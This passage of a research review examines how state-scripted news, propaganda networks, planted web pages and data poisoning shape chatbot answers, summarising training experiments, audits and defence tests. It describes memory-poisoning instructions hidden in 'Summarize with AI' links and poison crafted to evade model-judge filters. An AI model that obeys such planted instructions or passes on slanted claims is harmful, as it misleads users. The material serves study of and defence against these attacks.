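Only the third study changed a model's training data. The team continued pre-training Llama-2-13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same instruction tuning in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a Llama model that had received only the instruction tuning, and chose the one more favourable to China's government.

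After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, when about half would be expected if the extra training had no effect. Other state-controlled news also moved answers in the government's favour, but by less, and ordinary web pages had the smallest effect. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

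The experiment provides causal evidence, because the copies differed only in the text they trained on. It also shows that scripted news had more effect than other news about similar events. It doesn't establish the size of the effect in a commercial model, because the scripted articles came near the end of training, when text tends to influence a model more, and Llama-2 had trained on little other Chinese text that could contradict them. The 80% figure also counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a complete reversal.

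### Answers in Chinese and in English

The trained model became more favourable to China's government mainly in Chinese, with some effect in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. The team could therefore look for the same influence in models they could not train. If Chinese text mostly affects answers in Chinese, a chatbot should describe the government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

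In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages. The team translated one answer in each pair so that both appeared in the same language. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

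The fifth study used 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese, so the difference isn't limited to questions that researchers wrote.

Only the language of the question changed within each pair, so the language caused the difference, but the reason is less certain. Chinese text that the government didn't script may also be more favorable to China, because many of its writers are patriotic and censors delete criticism. The Llama copy trained on ordinary web pages supports this explanation. A model may also infer from the language that the user lives in China and adjust its tone, or its developer may have done less of the later training in Chinese. The government would still be responsible for any slant caused by censorship, but not for slant from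 the other causes.

The team also looked at vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that public health agencies influence models' answers too, especially where most speakers of a language live in one country. The mechanism may therefore apply to any institution that writes much of the text in a language.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

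With newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The effect therefore persisted in models newer than those in the *Nature* article, most of which their developers have retired. Developers have since released newer models than those in the replication.

The correlation doesn't show that state media caused the pattern. Countries with little press freedom may also have less independent text online for other reasons, and some have popular governments. The countries are also not fully independent cases, since four are Central Asian republics with a shared Soviet past. The pattern did not appear when the team asked models about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that models are just more polite in the languages of less free countries.

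Comparing languages also misses any slant that a model has in both. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both English and Chinese. Its developer's choices or Chinese regulation could explain this result better than web data. The new country comparison leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result omits many of the questions on which the model was most cautious.

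English is not a neutral baseline in these comparisons. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the mainly English training data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, and the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' positions on eight policy issues. This is also a correlation, and the pre-training datasets were too politically similar for the team to compare models trained on clearly different views. But the result suggests that the text people publish can slant a model without any government directing it.

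### Controlled and independent outlets in English crawls

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state outlets' own websites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets made from web crawls. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They reduced the seven levels of independence used by State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet, to two: independent (such as the BBC) and controlled (such as the Russian broadcaster RT).

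Among the state media pages in English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media made up very little of the data in either year. Combining the published shares gives these approximate figures:

| In English crawls | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled pages per 100,000 | 139 | 177 |
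| Independent pages per 100,000 | 220 | 11 |

Pages from controlled outlets became about a quarter more common, while pages from independent outlets almost disappeared. If independent outlets had stayed at 220 pages per 100,000, the controlled share in 2025 would have been about 45%.

The controlled share rose in two main steps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. The share then jumped from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% in early 2024, and kept rising. Li and colleagues infer that this second jump happened because publishers blocked web crawlers, since the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Changes in how the crawls were assembled could also have contributed.

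Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, such as protecting their copyright and subscription income. But when many independent publishers do so, more of the remaining news comes from outlets that don't need to charge readers. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. This slants the available news toward state media even if governments produce no new propaganda. The size of the slant is unknown because Li and colleagues did not count private news outlets or calculate state media's share of all news.

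The figures also depend on how the database classifies outlets. In 2025 it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America pages from earlier years also count as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is about 11 points lower than with the 2025 labels.

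Controlled outlets also cover subjects other than politics. The published examples include a Qatari newspaper's report on English football and a South African site's story about the singer Davido's new album. Counting such pages overstates how much political persuasion the data contains, but it does show which outlets' text remains available.

### Languages with little other text

State media matters much more in languages with few web pages. The last column of this table, which is the product of the two before it, shows controlled state media as a share of all pages in the language.

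| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of state media | Controlled, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
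| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The controlled shares for Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian are minimums, because over a third of the state media pages in each language are unrated in the dataset. A high total doesn't necessarily mean a slant towards a government, since all the state media in Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic comes from public broadcasters. The figures for each language also don't show which country the pages come from.

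Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese, 0.2%, is lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64%, but the two teams used different datasets and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared, even if it filled only part of a page. Li and colleagues' percentages may therefore understate the reach of state media in other languages too.

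### Retrieved state media and territorial disputes

Models can also look up state media when they answer a question. To test this, Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama-3.1-8B) which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in several languages. In one setup, the models retrieved only Russian state media for questions in Russian and only Ukrainian state media for questions in Ukrainian. In another, they searched state media from all the countries that claim the territory, whatever the language of the question.

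To measure geopolitical bias, they compared each answer with the country that Wikipedia gives as the territory's owner:

Δ = (*C* − *N*) ÷ *N*

Here *C* is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and *N* is the average rate for answers in the other claimants' languages. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, Δ is (80 − 40) ÷ 40, or 100%.

Retrieving one country's media moved answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles the country had published in English, presumably for foreign readers. With these articles, Δ exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. The English articles may be more slanted, or the models may follow English text more readily. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

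All four models answered more consistently across languages with the pooled articles than when they retrieved one country's media, but their agreement with Wikipedia was lowest with the pooled articles. Across all the state media tests, agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 cases and rose in 2. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of factuality, but Wikipedia is also the answer key, which gives it an advantage over any other source. An answer about a disputed border that differs from Wikipedia's is not always wrong.

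Pooling also doesn't guarantee balance when one side publishes far more. In a separate analysis, the team examined 215,984 English-language articles from controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the extracted statements on most Crimea-related subjects. In one example, a Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A search of these articles would usually have many more Russian versions available to retrieve.

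### Propaganda and poisoning

Little of the text in these studies clearly counts as poisoning, which requires an intention to change a model's behaviour. The scripted newspaper articles date from 2012 to 2022, almost entirely before the public release of ChatGPT, and their authors wrote them for human readers. Waight's team writes in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that it has no evidence that governments have tried to influence models, but it expects them to try in future if they have not already begun.

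There is still a case for treating the two alike. The governments meant to change what people believe, and a person who asks a chatbot about China may get the same slanted answer whether or not anyone intended to influence chatbots. Waight and colleagues add that users can't see the source in the model's answer. Someone who reads a party newspaper can allow for its politics, but a chatbot can present the same claim as neutral information.

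A government that both scripts news and censors criticism increases the amount of slanted text and reduces the amount of honest text that could weaken its effect. A laboratory poisoner usually can't remove honest text, and researchers in the training experiments left it in place when they added slanted text.

Intent still matters for defence, because only an organisation that writes for models, as some websites appear to do, has a reason to try to evade a filter. But intent may not be visible in the text. A ministry could keep its news archive free for citizens, then later keep it free because crawlers collect it, without changing a page. Removing all state media would avoid having to judge intent, but it would also remove public broadcasters' work and more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages.

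## Audits and incident reports from deployed chatbots

Researchers most often suspect the Pravda network of writing for chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the network as about 150 seemingly independent sites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers have since asked chatbots about false claims on these sites, and the share of answers repeating the claims has ranged from 5% to 33%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and the scoring.

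### The grooming claim

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, describes how the suspicion arose. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. Later investigators, including the American Sunlight Project, concluded that the sites apparently existed to flood models' training data rather than to reach human readers, a suspected tactic that became known as "LLM grooming".

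NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first widely cited test. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* gives the full breakdown: 33.55% of answers repeated the false claim, 18.22% gave no real response and 48.22% debunked it. Those percentages match 151, 82 and 217 answers out of 450, or 45 answers per chatbot.

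Sadeghi and Blachez also stated that the network publishes to influence AI. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of his own aim, but weaker evidence of what the people who run the Pravda sites intend. The audit can't show their intent either, because a chatbot that repeats a false article gives the same answer whether the article was written for people or to influence AI.

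### Citations and data voids

In April 2025, academics ran a similar test and got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. The team asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers. They counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim.

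Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four did both. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Of the other 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site, about two-thirds called the claim unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

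All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions (14) or to the questions about obscure stories (20). Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which so little reliable text exists that a few slanted pages dominate search results. A Pravda article about a major battle competes with reports from hundreds of newspapers. But if only Pravda sites carry a story about a particular laboratory in Armenia, a search for that story will return little else. The planted page then meets the retrieval condition described in the laboratory attacks on retrieval almost automatically.

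Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of question, not just obscure ones. This is persuasive about live search, but it doesn't settle whether grooming took place. A network that tried to influence chatbots but couldn't outrank newspapers would also appear only where newspapers had no coverage, and a model that had learned Pravda text in training wouldn't necessarily link to it in an answer. The team accepts that a campaign could target data voids on purpose, but doubts that this one does, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subjects. According to Lawfare, the two explanations can combine, because a story that has spread through enough fringe sites can fill a void on a subject that nobody else has written about.

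In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, looked at a wider group of sources. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages and with three wordings per subject. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site tied to an intelligence agency. Only two links led to the Pravda network, so a study that counted only Pravda links would have missed nearly all of these citations.

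These figures count citations, and a chatbot can cite RT to contradict it. The advantage of counting citations is that two people can usually agree on whether a link is there. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) also chose to count citations, arguing that there is no universal standard for judging bias.

### Newer chatbots and larger samples

NewsGuard later worked with NPR, the American public radio network, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, then put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in English. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When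 asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

NPR checked whether each answer opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three conditions counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims.

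In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, the comparable figure was 48%, the share of answers that debunked a claim. The improvement may be real, since the chatbots were newer, but the claims and scoring had also changed. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" in normal use and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which provided a baseline that most audits lack. A search failed if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim. Counting only complete failures, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claim in most cases. The risk of encountering propaganda therefore depends on which product a person uses, even within one company.

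A harder set of claims can make a large difference to an audit's results, as a July 2026 study shows. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. One claim alleged that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Five models answered questions about the claims in English, French and German. They endorsed the claim or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected the claim in some way in 52%. The other 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source.

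The largest audit appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, and Greene and Shapiro summarise it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Their system generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Each model answered each question about three times, which is enough to catch some of the random variation between answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions aligned with a Kremlin narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

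No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

| Audit | Questions and models | Answers | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | false Pravda claims, 10 chatbots | 450 | repeats the claim | 33.6% |
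| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 4 chatbots | 416 | confirms the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions in 5 languages, 4 chatbots | 300 | cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims, 5 models | – | endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | 180 | fails to debunk the claim fully | about 25% |
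| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, 5 models | nearly 90,000 | aligns with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

### The effect of wording, sample size and scoring

The ISD audit gives the clearest measurement of wording, because the subjects, languages and chatbots stayed the same. Neutral questions, such as how European states support Ukrainian refugees, brought up Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers. Biased questions did so in 18%. "Malicious" questions, which demanded sources for an opinion the user had already settled on, did so in 24%. The overall figure is a weighted average:

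overall rate = *w*(neutral) × 11% + *w*(biased) × 18% + *w*(malicious) × 24%

where each *w* is the share of questions with that wording. ISD used equal shares and got 18%. If 90% of real users asked neutral questions and the rest divided evenly between the other two wordings, the same chatbots would score 12%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real shares. ChatGPT was the most sensitive to wording and cited Russian sources almost three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok's rate hardly moved, so a different mix of questions could also change which chatbot looks worst.

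Small samples add uncertainty. In May 2025 Claude answered 3 of NewsGuard's 45 questions (6.7%) with false information, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 18%. NewsGuard found that Claude did worse in 2026, but chance can account for part of any change between samples this small, and some of the false claims were new. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) ranked five chatbots on four provocative questions in Latvian and Russian, so one unusual answer could have changed the order.

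The number of answers can also exaggerate the size of a sample. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent answers, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With NPR's 180 answers and a rate of 75%, this gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. But those answers concern only 15 false claims, and a claim that is hard for one chatbot is probably hard for the others. If all the answers about a claim succeeded or failed together, *n* would in effect be 15 and the margin would be 22 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers have the same weakness, since three of their four chatbots gave the same verdict almost every time they were asked the same question.

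In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and neglecting the uncertainty in models' answers. They attribute the high figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. Small scale alone can't explain those figures, because a small but representative sample is about as likely to underestimate as to overestimate, and Alyukov and colleagues got 5% with 13 questions. Question selection is a better explanation, since an auditor looking for failures will tend to pick claims and wordings that produce them. A larger audit also doesn't correct scoring errors. An automated system that overlooks subtle agreement with a narrative will still overlook it when scoring 90,000 answers.

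An audit's result depends on how it scores answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Demos's figure of 16.6% would be 47.5% if it also counted answers that left out the sanctioned source. NewsGuard's 33.6% in 2025 would be 51.8% if a chatbot had to debunk a claim to pass, a standard close to the one NPR later used. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's separate category for debunked claims suggests that it tried to separate the two, but outsiders can't check how it classified answers that both repeated and doubted a claim.

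One answer in the NPR test shows how hard such cases are. The researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France stayed there illegally. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the French magazine *Le Point*, which led Meta AI to attribute the story to the magazine, although *Le Point* had never published it. In its sixth paragraph, the chatbot added that it had found no official confirmation. A careful reader who got that far might have doubted the claim, but anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed it.

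### Training or live search

These percentages don't show how a false claim got into an answer. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote mainly about the data that chatbots retrieve, and also mentioned search results and web crawlers. Meduza reported the same audit in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but wrote that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". The audit recorded answers, which could look the same whether a chatbot retrieved a claim or learned it in training.

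The claim could also have come from the question. A user who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has already supplied the false story, and a model that tends to accept what users tell it could repeat the story even if it had never been exposed to a Russian article. Alyukov and colleagues also could not rule out that the models made up some of the false answers, though they consider this unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question.

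A link in a chatbot's answer shows that the software found a page, but not that the page determined the answer. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have caused the failures, or the claims with the most state-aligned coverage may have been the hardest to get right.

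An auditor could distinguish answers drawn from training data from those drawn from web search by asking the same model the same question with search on and off. The date of a claim can also help. NPR asked about the monastery in mid-July 2026, only weeks after the attack, so the chatbots' correct answers almost certainly came from pages they had just retrieved. A claim that had circulated since 2022 could have come from either source. The audits by Alyukov and colleagues, ISD and NPR tested chatbots with web access, as ordinary users encounter them, and did not compare the two settings. That suits an auditor who wants to know what users see. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* states the limit explicitly, describing an audit framework whose goal is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

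Some auditors also test models that the public doesn't use. Demos included GPT-4.1 Mini, and OpenAI replied that it had offered this model only to developers and had since retired it. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has built-in tools for checking context. These objections are fair with regard to ChatGPT users. But other companies build their own services on models from developer interfaces, and their customers may not get the protections of the finished product.

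Fixing one route does not fix the other. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data, but this does not stop a search tool from fetching pages from them later. Blocking the domains in search would not remove what a model had already learned from them. The route also matters for accurate text. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

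### Planted pages

Reports of individual incidents complement the audits because some identify who planted the text. They prove that someone can change a deployed chatbot's answers, but not how often this happens, since failed attempts rarely make the news. They also seldom establish how long the effect lasted.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain announced that he had planted a claim about himself. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he spent about 20 minutes creating a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Gemini then presented him as a champion. The cause is unusually clear because, as with the invented name in the Gibble experiment, nobody else had any reason to write about the subject. The topic was also close to a perfect data void. Gizmodo points out that it had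 almost no search interest, so one page was enough to dominate it. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* calls the experiment simple and says it exposed a serious flaw.

A false report about Donald Trump suggests that even a famous subject can have gaps in reliable coverage where specific claims are concerned. Members of a Reddit group devoted to "poisoning" AI posted that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice-president bit him. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that, for a time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the rabies claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. AdNews found that the answer had apparently been corrected by 19 August, but does not say how many people saw it or when it disappeared. Millions of pages discuss Trump, but hardly any reliable page would have had a reason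 to deny that he had died of rabies on that date.

The group had 46,000 followers, and Reddit declined to act against it because it considered the posts clear satire. A person would see the joke at once, since the post gave the vice-president's age as 205. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement hopes to make future models less useful by corrupting their training data. The rabies answer is poor evidence that this works. It appeared within weeks in a product that summarises search results, so it is much more likely to have come from live search than from training, and correcting one summary was enough to remove it.

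Governments can pay for the same kind of writing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* relays an August 2026 report in the *Guardian* about an Israeli-funded site that posed as an American think tank. The *Guardian* described an effort to prepare chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The site published about a hundred unsigned "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days. Together they contained more than half a million words. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The money and the volume are evidence of the effort behind the campaign, but they don't measure its effect on chatbots. The NewsGuard audit did measure chatbots' answers, but it had to infer the purpose of the text.

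### Instructions hidden in links

A company can also try to influence an assistant through the user's own account. Many assistants store facts about a user, such as a preferred format, and use them in later conversations. In February, Microsoft (2026) described businesses that had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prepared request that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may treat the advertisement as the user's own preference from then on.

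Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one came from a security vendor. Ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available. Gibble could use this method without publishing any reviews, but it would reach only people who clicked.

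Microsoft verified the attempts by reading the links. It did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The example of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. A stored instruction could still last longer than a planted web page, because better pages can't outrank it and it stays until the user or the company deletes it. An audit run from new accounts, like ISD's, would not detect it.

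### Reference pages as a route between models

Encyclopedias can carry slanted text from obscure sites to chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, warned that this could get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT, whose material the network republishes. It also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers did not mention the network's links to Russia, even though some of the sources they listed documented those links. The findings don't establish that the content reached the chatbots through Wikipedia, but developers use Wikipedia heavily in training, and a claim looks more reliable to readers with a footnote in an encyclopedia than on an unknown news site.

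Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025, could pass bias from one model to another because xAI's chatbot Grok generates its articles. If Grok describes a politician too favourably in an article and another company's chatbot retrieves it, the slant can pass to the second chatbot's answer without distillation or any other training. The user sees a link to an encyclopedia, which may look like independent confirmation of a claim that came from Grok. Counting links to Grokipedia would show how often chatbots cite it, but not whether they had adopted any slant from it. To test that, an auditor would need to compare answers to the same questions with and without the Grokipedia article among the retrieved pages.

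## Tests of defences

By the time an audit of a deployed chatbot finds slanted answers, users may already have read them. Developers can act earlier by filtering training data, screening whole datasets, auditing the finished model or checking the documents it retrieves. Testing a filter requires measuring both its detection rate (the share of poisoned items it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of clean items it flags).

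Even a filter that does well on both can flag mostly clean data, because poison is rare. Suppose 25 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, a poisoning rate *p* of 0.25%, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 22.5 poisoned samples and about 499 clean ones:

clean samples flagged per poisoned one = 0.05 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (0.90 × *p*) ≈ 22

A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses 5% of the good data but cuts the poisoning rate to less than 0.03%, which may be worthwhile. Checking the flagged samples by hand is much less attractive, because staff would have to read about 470,000 of them for a dataset the size of *Rufus-Air*'s (9.01 million samples).

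### Filters for visible bias

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether existing filters would catch the Gibble advertisements in the teacher's training data. They first tried perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, because text with high perplexity may be garbled or tampered with. The poisoned replies had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean replies, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would tend to remove clean samples first. The poisoned replies probably scored lower because a language model wrote the advertisements. Low perplexity would be a poor warning sign, though, because developers now train on a lot of model-written text.

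Three bias detectors did no better. A toxicity classifier found nothing toxic in either the poisoned or the clean replies, and a test for hurtful language gave them almost identical scores (0.008 and 0.006). The third, which measures attitudes towards social groups, rated 61.4% of the clean replies as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. All three detect hostility, which a polite recommendation for a shop doesn't contain, so a company that relies on them has no protection against commercial bias.

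The team also had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters score samples for many kinds of bias, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme). The advertisements got low scores, similar to those of clean samples from five other tasks. This failure is more serious because the model's instructions covered a broad range of biases. However, the attackers had revised their advertisements using a similar scoring model. Advertisements written in a single attempt averaged 2.8, and revised ones averaged 1.6.

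Chaudhari and colleagues propose giving the judge separate rules for each task, but they did not test this. A rule that review summaries must not suggest other products would catch Gibble, and a list of approved software libraries would catch the unverified library. However, someone would have to foresee each kind of bias, and few people would anticipate one that sets children's poems in Texas.

Filters for more dangerous content also miss some of it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful training data can pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses.

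### Filters for hidden bias

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against their attacks, which planted hidden preferences for Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. One was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. Some of the others gave the defender information that a real developer would not have, such as a full description of the attack or a clean version of the dataset.

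They first checked that their filters worked on more obvious poison. A word-frequency filter, which removes samples containing unusually common words, caught every sample with a conspicuous trigger word and flagged no clean ones. A model judge also caught them all, with a false-positive rate of 6%. The same methods did very little against the hidden preferences. The last column below averages the results for four student models and four targets, using data written by Gemma-3.

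| Defence | Poisoned samples flagged | Students' answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random deletion of a tenth | – | 56% |
| Word frequency, attack unknown | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, clean version available | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Model judge, attack unknown | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Model judge, attack described | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | – | 36% |

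Students trained on clean data almost never named the target. Deleting samples at random is unlikely to have strengthened the bias, so the rise from 51% to 56% suggests that differences of about five points are noise. Only paraphrasing clearly helped, cutting the rate by about a third compared with random deletion, but it required another model to rewrite the whole dataset.

The filters flagged clean data at about the same rate as poisoned data. On a clean dataset, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of samples, and the judge given no information about the attack wrongly flagged 7.8%. That judge was more likely to remove a clean sample than a poisoned one.

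The test was hard for two reasons. Every sample in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so a filter that removed 5% of them left a dataset that was still entirely poisoned. The attackers had also used GPT-5.1-mini, the model behind the judges, to discard any answer in which it detected favour towards the target, so the datasets contained only answers that the same model had already passed. A judge based on a different model might catch more, but the attackers could filter their data with that model too.

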